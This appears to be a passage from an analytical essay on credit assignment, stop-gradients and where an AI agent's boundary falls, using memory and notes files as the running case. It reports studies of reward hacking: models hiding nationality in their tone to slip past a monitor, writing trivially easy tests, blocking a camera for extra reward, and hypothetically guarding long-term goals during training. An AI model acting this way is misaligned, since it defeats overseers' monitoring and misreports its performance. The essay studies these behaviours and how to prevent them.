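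The safety argument depends on a harder case, in which a system gives up present performance for a benefit that training never rewards. Suppose the debugging assistant learns to spend time on notes in the morning because they help in the afternoon. It may keep doing this late on Friday, when the notes can help only on Monday. Training would discourage late notes if they lowered Friday's score and the assistant could tell that the session was nearly over. If it couldn't tell, the benefit of morning notes could sustain the habit all day.

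Krueger and colleagues' tests can't settle whether a system that learns to make sacrifices for later reward over short delays will also make them over longer ones. Their learners had a horizon of one step, so they had no shorter delay to learn from. A test would need to reward such sacrifices over short delays and then check for them over longer ones.

### Goals that reach beyond training

A model might also acquire a goal that extends further into the future than any reward it received. Carlsmith imagines a model that gets rewards for collecting gold coins within a limited period. It could learn to want as many coins as possible in that period, or as many as possible over all time. If it never has to choose between coins now and coins later, both goals may lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

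Carlsmith expects longer-term goals mainly because goals don't have a time limit by default. A model that learns to solve a maths problem may still have the goal of solving it after its five minutes run out. It may also measure time in tokens or simulated steps, so a time limit learned in training needn't match any period of calendar time. Carlsmith gives humans as a comparison, since some of them care about the next trillion years although evolution has run for only a few billion.

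Acting on a longer-term goal often lowers a model's reward. A model given five minutes to solve a problem will score badly if it spends them writing a public appeal for someone to solve it next century. Developers can also look for such goals by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more later, then training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because afterwards it might refuse the offer to protect its goal.

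Carlsmith also considers whether gradient descent might turn a model's short-term goal into a long-term one because doing so increases its reward in training. A model with a long-term goal may behave well in training so that developers don't change that goal. But gradient descent makes tiny changes to the parameters, and each one would have to improve the reward. Carlsmith doubts that the goal could change this way but doesn't rule it out.

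These are arguments rather than experimental findings. If they are right, blocking credit at the notes file would offer little protection, because a model with a long-term goal could work out for itself which notes would serve that goal.

### Effects that remain behind a stop-gradient

A stop-gradient prevents training from using an effect but does not remove it. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson (2023) study an AI system that predicts the probability of an event and can influence the event by publishing its prediction. For example, a forecast of a bank run might frighten customers into withdrawing their money.

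Suppose the probability of a run is 0.2 if the system forecasts 0, and rises by half of whatever it forecasts. Writing *p* for the forecast and *f*(*p*) for the resulting probability gives

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

The system receives a score *S* that rewards accurate probabilities. With a stop-gradient, written ⊥, training treats the probability of a run as fixed when it adjusts the forecast. The formula in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) then becomes, for a single event,

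$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S\bigl(p,\perp f(p)\bigr) = g'(p)\,\bigl(f(p)-p\bigr),$$

where $g'(p)$ depends on the scoring rule and equals 2 for a score based on squared error. Training raises the forecast when it is below the probability it produces and lowers it when it is above. It stops at 0.4, because a forecast of 0.4 produces a probability of 0.4. A forecast that matches the probability it causes is called a fixed point.

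If the system first forecasts a bank run with probability 0, then sets each new forecast to the probability that resulted from its last one, it forecasts 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and approaches 0.4. The forecasts raise the chance of a bank run from 0.2 to nearly 0.4, although training never rewarded the system for causing one.

Without the stop-gradient, the system does best by forecasting 0, because the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1*p*. The true probability is then 0.2, so the forecast is false, but it does less harm. If the forecast affected the outcome differently, optimising that effect could do more harm.

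Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stop-gradient because it leads to accurate forecasts and doesn't train the system to choose among outcomes. They acknowledge that the outcomes can still be bad. If there are several fixed points, which one the system reaches depends on where it starts and how it searches. They consider it safest for a system to predict only things it can't influence.

Treutlein and Hudson also explain how a change of training method can undo the stop-gradient. If training treats the forecast as an action and the score as its reward, the score-function estimator includes the forecast's effect on the world. In the bank example, it would push the forecast towards 0. Q-learning over possible forecasts would favour the same answer, as would an outer loop that chose training settings by their total score. They derived these conclusions mathematically and didn't test them in experiments.

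### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block credit between steps but still want the system to prepare for the future. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent learns to maximise

$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. No later reward counts towards the action. The overseer may predict what will happen next but shouldn't base its approval on what actually does. The agent can then learn to write for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee.

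In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues test this with a text store. A language model receives a loan application and rewrites it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the application after seeing only the rewritten text, so the first step is a write and the second is a read. In the data they constructed, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

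With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Its decisions scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality hardly affected its performance. The researchers ran each method five times.

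The hidden message may not have been an attempt to avoid the monitor. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the nationality. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which were easier to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on better tests that it hadn't seen. In each experiment, both methods used the same rewards and differed in whether later rewards trained earlier steps. These comparisons are the best direct evidence that blocking credit can prevent a system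 from writing to improve its own future score.

In a third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected the box going in, but the agent could block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with MONA, an ordinary neural-network agent blocked the camera and collected the extra reward in 91.5% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the MONA agent. The ordinary agent behaved as intended in 7.7% of cases, and the MONA agent in 99.9%.

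The source of approval matters as much as the block. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with a frozen model making the final decision, and used the result of that decision as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its text, because the frozen model's decisions responded to that signal. No credit passed back from the agent's own later steps, but the agent's rewriting was still trained on the outcome of another model reading the text. Hy-Memory uses a frozen answering model in much the same way to make its notes more useful.

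Farquhar and colleagues also analysed the incentives mathematically. A MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for instance by misleading a human rater. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. The analysis covers only what training rewards, and a model may exploit its rewards for other reasons, including tendencies it learned earlier.

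MONA can also reduce performance, because an agent won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues developed it for future systems whose strategies may be too complicated for people to evaluate, and they don't recommend it for today's systems.

Heath, an independent researcher, tested using a learned model to supply the approval in the camera task. One part of the model estimated the probability that the agent would behave as intended, and another the probability that it would cheat. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to cheat. The approval model had also learned to recognise cheating, whereas MONA is meant to work even when the overseer can't recognise it.

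## Whether the agent ends where credit assignment stops

Graves and colleagues drew a dashed line that puts the Neural Turing Machine's memory on the same side as its controller. The controller exchanges numbers with both the memory and the outside world, so the exchange of information doesn't explain where the line falls. One difference between the two is that derivatives pass through the memory. This suggests a general criterion under which an agent ends where credit assignment stops.

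Graves and colleagues called everything that credit assignment reaches a circuit. They didn't propose this criterion or any other theory of where agents end.

### Three versions

The criterion can be made precise in at least three ways. All three are reconstructions from how researchers build and train these systems, and no particular author defends them.

Under the derivative version of this view, a memory is part of the agent if derivatives of the agent's objective pass through it. This includes the memory slots of a Neural Turing Machine but excludes all text files.

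If credit assignment defines the agent's boundary, a memory is part of the agent when any kind of credit from the training objective trains the writes to it. A text file can therefore be part of the agent if later rewards trained the model that writes it.

The horizon version adds a time limit, under which a memory belongs to the agent only for the length of the credit horizon. Hy-Memory's credit horizon is about 50 turns, so a note would be part of the agent for that long and part of the environment afterward, even if its text stayed the same.

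### The argument and its premises

The argument for ending the agent where credit assignment stops is that parts form one agent when training adjusts them together towards one objective, and credit paths show which parts those are. On this view, a store that no credit passes through is outside the agent, which takes it as given.

The first premise explains why a controller and its write head count as one thing although they are separate boxes in a diagram. But many systems include parts that training for the current task never changed, such as an encoder that turns text into embeddings. A defender could say that a frozen encoder belongs to the environment, like a camera that a designer fits to a robot. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot's camera this way. That answer is consistent, but it can leave very little of the agent.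 If only a small search component is trained on the debugging assistant's work, the language model that does the debugging becomes part of that component's environment.

The second premise has a different weakness. A credit path passes through the memory and ends at the write rule. In the two-parameter agent, training adjusts *a* and *b*, and the memory *m* lies on the path between them. If the agent includes only the parts that training adjusts, it excludes the NTM's slots, and the criterion fails on the example that suggested it. The natural fix is to include whatever lies on a path between parts that training adjusts together. That would include the slots, but also anything else on such a path.

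Credit paths are also easy to miss. Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop can reward actions with delayed benefits even when the inner training ignores those benefits. A developer who rewords a prompt after reading bad notes is also adjusting the write rule based on later outcomes. A defender of the criterion can count both as credit assignment, but then almost every notes file in a maintained product is part of its agent, and the criterion excludes very little.

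The conclusion depends on what "given" means. With a stop-gradient on its memory, the two-parameter agent's training treats the stored 0.5 as a fixed number. But a running assistant can correct or delete a line in its notes five minutes after writing it, so the notes aren't given in the way the weather is. A defender can reply that "given" refers only to training. That makes the conclusion true, but as a description of which quantities an update holds fixed. Calling that limit the edge of the agent still requires a reason.

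### A network frozen at deployment

Once training ends, an NTM computes no losses or gradients, but it still writes to its slots, reads from them, and copies sequences as well as it did before. If a component belongs to the agent only while it is receiving credit, then neither the memory nor the controller is part of the agent after training.

The published definition closest to the credit criterion has a similar consequence. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only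 10% of the time, that probability falls to 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy won't adapt.

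This is some evidence that being an agent is linked to being open to adjustment. It doesn't settle where a memory belongs, because Kenton and colleagues asked which systems are agents, not which parts belong to one. Frozen language models also make the test harder to apply. Suppose such a model reads in its notes that a command which used to list files now deletes them. It may stop using the command without any change to its parameters. The running system then adapts because of its notes file, which the derivative version always leaves out and the credit version often leaves out.

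A defender could say that a memory belongs to the agent if credit assignment trained the writes to it before deployment. The agent would then not disappear at deployment, and the NTM's slots would still be part of it. But membership would depend on history alone. If an engineer worked out the copying network's 17,000 parameters by hand and typed them in, the typed machine would do the same thing as the trained one with every input, yet only the trained one's memory would count as part of the agent.

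### A simulator that gradients cross

A differentiable simulator is a physics program that also computes how its results change with its inputs. Suppose an agent pushes a simulated block with force *a*, the block slides 2*a*, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target at 1. With *a* = 0.3, the block stops at 0.6. The derivative of the loss with respect to *a* is −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. The factor of 2 comes from the physics of the simulated block and floor.

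The block's position works like a memory because the agent changes it, can look at it later, and receives gradient through it. If the agent extends as far as gradient flows, the block is part of the agent, even though it's there to represent the world. Excluding the block because it has no trained parameters would also exclude the memory slots of a Neural Turing Machine, which have none either.

Training doesn't need these derivatives. If the agent adds random noise to its push, the score-function estimator also gives −0.8 on average, without looking inside the simulator. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, study how to combine the two estimates. Writing $\hat g_1$ for the estimate through the simulator and $\hat g_0$ for the score-function estimate, they use

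$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_0]+\mathrm{Var}[\hat g_1]}.$$

If the score-function estimate has a variance of 9 and the other a variance of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.9. It would be odd to conclude that nine tenths of the block belongs to the agent. One of Onoda and colleagues' methods also runs a statistical test for sudden jumps, such as those that collisions cause, and sets $\alpha$ to zero when the test fails. On the derivative version, the block would then stop being part of the agent at one update and become part of it again at the next. Onoda and colleagues choose between the estimates to reduce noise and error, and the agent's task stays the same throughout.

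The credit version is at least stable, since reward trains the push whichever estimate the program uses. But it counts the block as part of the agent in both cases, along with every other object that a reward-trained agent learns to move. A narrower rule would count a write only if training reinforces it because the agent reads the result later. This would exclude a block that the agent has to deliver but include one that it learns to leave at a junction as a marker. The narrower rule is clearly better, but it depends on what the block is for.

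### Several agents and one light switch

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks a prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees how the last visitor left the switch and can change it. They may also announce that everyone has visited. The group gets a reward of 1 if this is true and −1 if it is false. The prisoners have no other way to communicate, so the switch is a one-bit memory they all share.

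The researchers compared two ways of training. In Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), setting the switch is one more action, and each agent learns the value of its actions from the shared reward. No gradient passes between agents. In Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), the switch holds a real number with some noise added during training, so the error in a later visitor's predictions can pass back through the switch to the agent that set it. After training, the program rounds the number to on or off.

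With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, DIAL did best when the agents shared parameters. RIAL with separate parameters did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

This is partly because a credit path can exist without carrying a useful signal. Foerster and colleagues explain this with a smaller game. A sender sees a 0 or a 1 and passes one bit to a receiver, which sees another digit and then acts. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on both digits and the action. Until the receiver has learned to use the bit, every message leads to +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the reward doesn't favor either message. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, and doesn't average out to zero.

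Under the derivative version, the DIAL prisoners are one agent and the RIAL prisoners are several. This matches Foerster and colleagues' description of RIAL with separate parameters, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Under the credit version, all the prisoners are one agent with either method, because the shared reward trains every use of the switch in both.

A defender of this view might accept that a group is a single learner during training, which is fairly natural in DIAL because one central program computes all the updates. After training, though, each prisoner acts alone, sees only its own cell or the room, and can't tell what the others know. Predicting what a prisoner will do then requires treating it separately, and the gradients that once joined it to the others don't help.

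Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers a group of agents from the position of one member. Suppose a door opens only when two agents push it, and the partner pushes 90% of the time. The first agent can treat the partner as part of an environment in which its own pushes open the door 90% of the time. Malenfant proves that folding the partners into the environment in this way does not change the first agent's experience or expected reward, as long as the partners' policies stay fixed within an episode. If the partner's learning then lowers its rate to 60%, the first agent's environment changes, because its pushes now open the door only 60% of the time.

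Malenfant describes this by saying that learning among peers "makes the boundary move". One could just as accurately say that the boundary stays around the first agent and the world outside it changes. The proof is compatible with both descriptions, so it can't show that learning fixes where an agent ends.

### A stop-gradient inside one agent

With a stop-gradient between the two-parameter agent's write and its read, training assigns credit to *b* but not to *a*. All three versions then place the memory outside the agent and leave only *b* inside. This is accurate in one respect, because training would adjust *b* in exactly the same way if another program had supplied the 0.5. But the stop-gradient is one line of code that a programmer added, and the system still writes and answers as it did before.

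Stop-gradients inside agents are common. Foerster and colleagues built on the deep Q-network, a standard design that blocks the gradient through its training targets. These targets are computed partly by a frozen copy of the network, which their program refreshed every 100 episodes. It would make no sense to treat the copy as part of the prisoner's world, since using one is an ordinary way to stabilise training.

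The credit version does better with MERLIN. Reward prediction trains what MERLIN stores, but the policy's gradient doesn't, so the memory is inside the agent on the credit version and outside it on the derivative version. The credit version can't count the two-parameter agent's memory as inside in the same way, because nothing else trains the write.

### Two identical notes files

Suppose two debugging assistants keep identical notes files, each with a line from Friday about the fix that crashed the build. The first assistant's writer, the component that writes its notes, was trained on rewards from later sessions, as in Memory-R2. The second assistant's writer follows a prompt and has never been trained on later outcomes.

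On Monday both assistants read the line and avoid the fix, and deleting either assistant's file would do equal damage. If someone swapped the files overnight, neither assistant would behave differently. Yet on the credit version, only the first file is part of its agent.

The defender can correctly point out that if Monday's work started to need build numbers, further training would teach only the first writer to record them. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues apply to whole systems, but it distinguishes only the two writers, not the two files.

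The table shows where each version puts the memory. For the prisoners, it shows whether the switch joins them into one agent.

| Case | Derivative version | Credit version | Horizon version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen NTM, counting only current credit | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Frozen NTM, counting past training | Inside | Inside | Inside for delays that training covered |
| Block in a differentiable simulator | Inside | Inside | Inside within the credit horizon |
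| Prisoners training with DIAL | One agent | One agent | One agent within an episode |
| Prisoners training with RIAL | Several agents | One agent | One agent within an episode |
| Stop-gradient in the two-parameter agent | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Notes from a reward-trained writer | Outside | Inside | Inside until the credit horizon |
| Notes from a prompted writer | Outside | Outside | Outside |

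None of the columns matches the ordinary idea of an agent in every case. The derivative version does worst, because its answer can change with the choice of estimator. The horizon version is more useful for describing time than place. Like Carlsmith's incentivised episode, it shows how far ahead training gives a system reason to act. But a note may still be the system's own beyond that point, especially since the same write rule produced it.

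### Control

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* treats whatever an agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a stop-gradient doesn't move the boundary. This criterion handles several of the cases well. The NTM's controller can overwrite its slots arbitrarily, so they are inside the agent both before and after deployment. The simulated block is outside because it obeys the simulator's physics. The prisoners remain separate under both training methods because none of them can decide what another will do.

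The two notes files also get the same answer, as they should if only the running system matters, and that answer depends on who can edit them. A file that only the assistant can edit is inside the agent, and one that colleagues or a clean-up program can also edit is at best partly inside. Control comes in degrees, and *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings.

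Defining the agent as whatever it can change arbitrarily can include too much or too little. A blank whiteboard in an empty office would count as part of the person holding the pen. A frozen network can't change its own parameters, so a strict reading would put them outside the agent, even though they determine its behaviour.

### Function, and memory in the environment

Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that whether a resource is part of someone's mind depends on the role it plays. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he learns in a notebook and consults it whenever he needs to. They hold that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what ordinary memory does for other people.

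By this standard, both notes files are inside the agent if the assistant always has access to them and routinely relies on them. Freezing the network or adding a stop-gradient doesn't change this. The block in the simulator is outside unless the agent uses it to remember something. The prisoners' switch is harder to place because it serves as a memory for the group, but no single prisoner can consult it at will.

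Martin and colleagues formalized part of this idea. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent saw a particular other thing earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded down knows that the page was once unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be removed from it without losing information about what comes next, so the agent doesn't have to remember what the artifact already implies.

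The researchers then measured how much internal capacity an artifact can replace. Simple agents learned to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a path visible on the floor. Capacity was the number of weights an agent had for each action. With the shortest path visible, agents with 16 weights earned more reward than agents with 64 weights and no path. By their measure, the environment supplied up to 48 weights' worth of memory. Without a path, agents with fewer than 256 weights couldn't reach the goal.

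Martin (2026) explained the reasoning behind this measure in a talk with the same title as the paper. Martin assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. On this assumption, if an agent reaches the goal with less than that amount, the environment must have supplied the rest.

The first assumption is doubtful for a path the researchers drew. The agent had never walked that path, so the path gave it new information rather than a reminder. A signpost also reduces how much a traveller must remember, but mainly by making the journey easier. The other experiments add to this doubt. Agents with 256 weights did at least as well as agents with 400 when the floor showed a random path or a set of geometric landmarks, and the landmarks were not a record of anyone's behaviour.

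In a further experiment, which comes closer to memory in the usual sense, the agent left a gradually fading trail on the squares it visited. An agent with 256 weights that could see its trail matched a larger agent without one. For agents with 400 weights, the result was not statistically significant. So the evidence for this kind of memory is positive but limited, and it comes from one simple type of agent.

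The agent's only reward in this experiment was for reaching the goal. A move gained credit for bringing the agent closer, and it left a trail whether or not the trail was useful. If the trail lasted into the next episode, the help it gave there added nothing to the credit of the moves that made it, because ordinary Q-learning ignores rewards from later episodes. The agent could therefore benefit from its own writes without being trained to make them for that purpose. Martin lists as an open question whether agents can learn to create helpful artifacts intentionally.

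Martin and colleagues keep the agent's usual boundary rather than counting the trail as part of the agent, and they argue that a memory process can extend across that boundary. They separate the question of whether something serves as an agent's memory from the question of whether it is part of the agent, while the credit criterion conflates the two. A notes file can clearly serve as memory, whether or not it is part of the agent.

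### The choice of frame

These disagreements may have no single resolution. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices that includes where to draw the system's boundary. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Whether it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person who acts and observes depends on the activity.

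In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) shows that some things depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn, while others don't. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before passing it to the network. A researcher can count this step as part of either the agent or the environment, and the program will learn in the same way.

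Where the boundary is drawn changes what the theory guarantees, even when the learner and its behavior stay the same. Suppose two situations are equally common, one always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the learner can't distinguish them. It predicts 0.5 for both. If the boundary is drawn so that they count as two observations, the prediction is wrong each time. If they count as one observation with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second.

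Frame-dependence explains why the columns of the table disagree even though none contains a factual error. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that some may be better for predicting and explaining. They present their argument as philosophy, not as a proof. Some facts don't depend on the frame, such as whether Monday's result adjusts the rule behind Friday's note. But whether to call the limit of credit assignment the edge of the agent is still a choice.

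### What the criterion can and can't answer

The credit criterion is a good guide to what training has shaped. If later rewards trained a writer, its notes are likely to suit whatever read them during training, sometimes in ways people miss, as in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. If no credit passed through the memory store, a developer who finds something odd in the notes should look first at the prompt, at earlier training on other tasks, or at how the team selected that version of the system.

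The point where credit assignment stops is a poor guide to what a running system can do. An assistant with a frozen model and a prompted writer can still carry a plan from Friday to Monday in its notes file, even if no later outcome has ever been used to train what it writes. A safety test that empties the file before each session would miss this.

The criterion also does not settle who is responsible for the notes. Suppose an assistant writes down a customer's password and repeats it in someone else's session. The customer suffers the same harm whether rewards or a prompt shaped how the assistant writes notes. Responsibility more plausibly depends on who deployed the assistant, who could read and delete its notes, and who should have foreseen the leak. If it depended on credit assignment, a company could avoid responsibility for its assistant's notes by adding a stop-gradient or shortening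 the training window.
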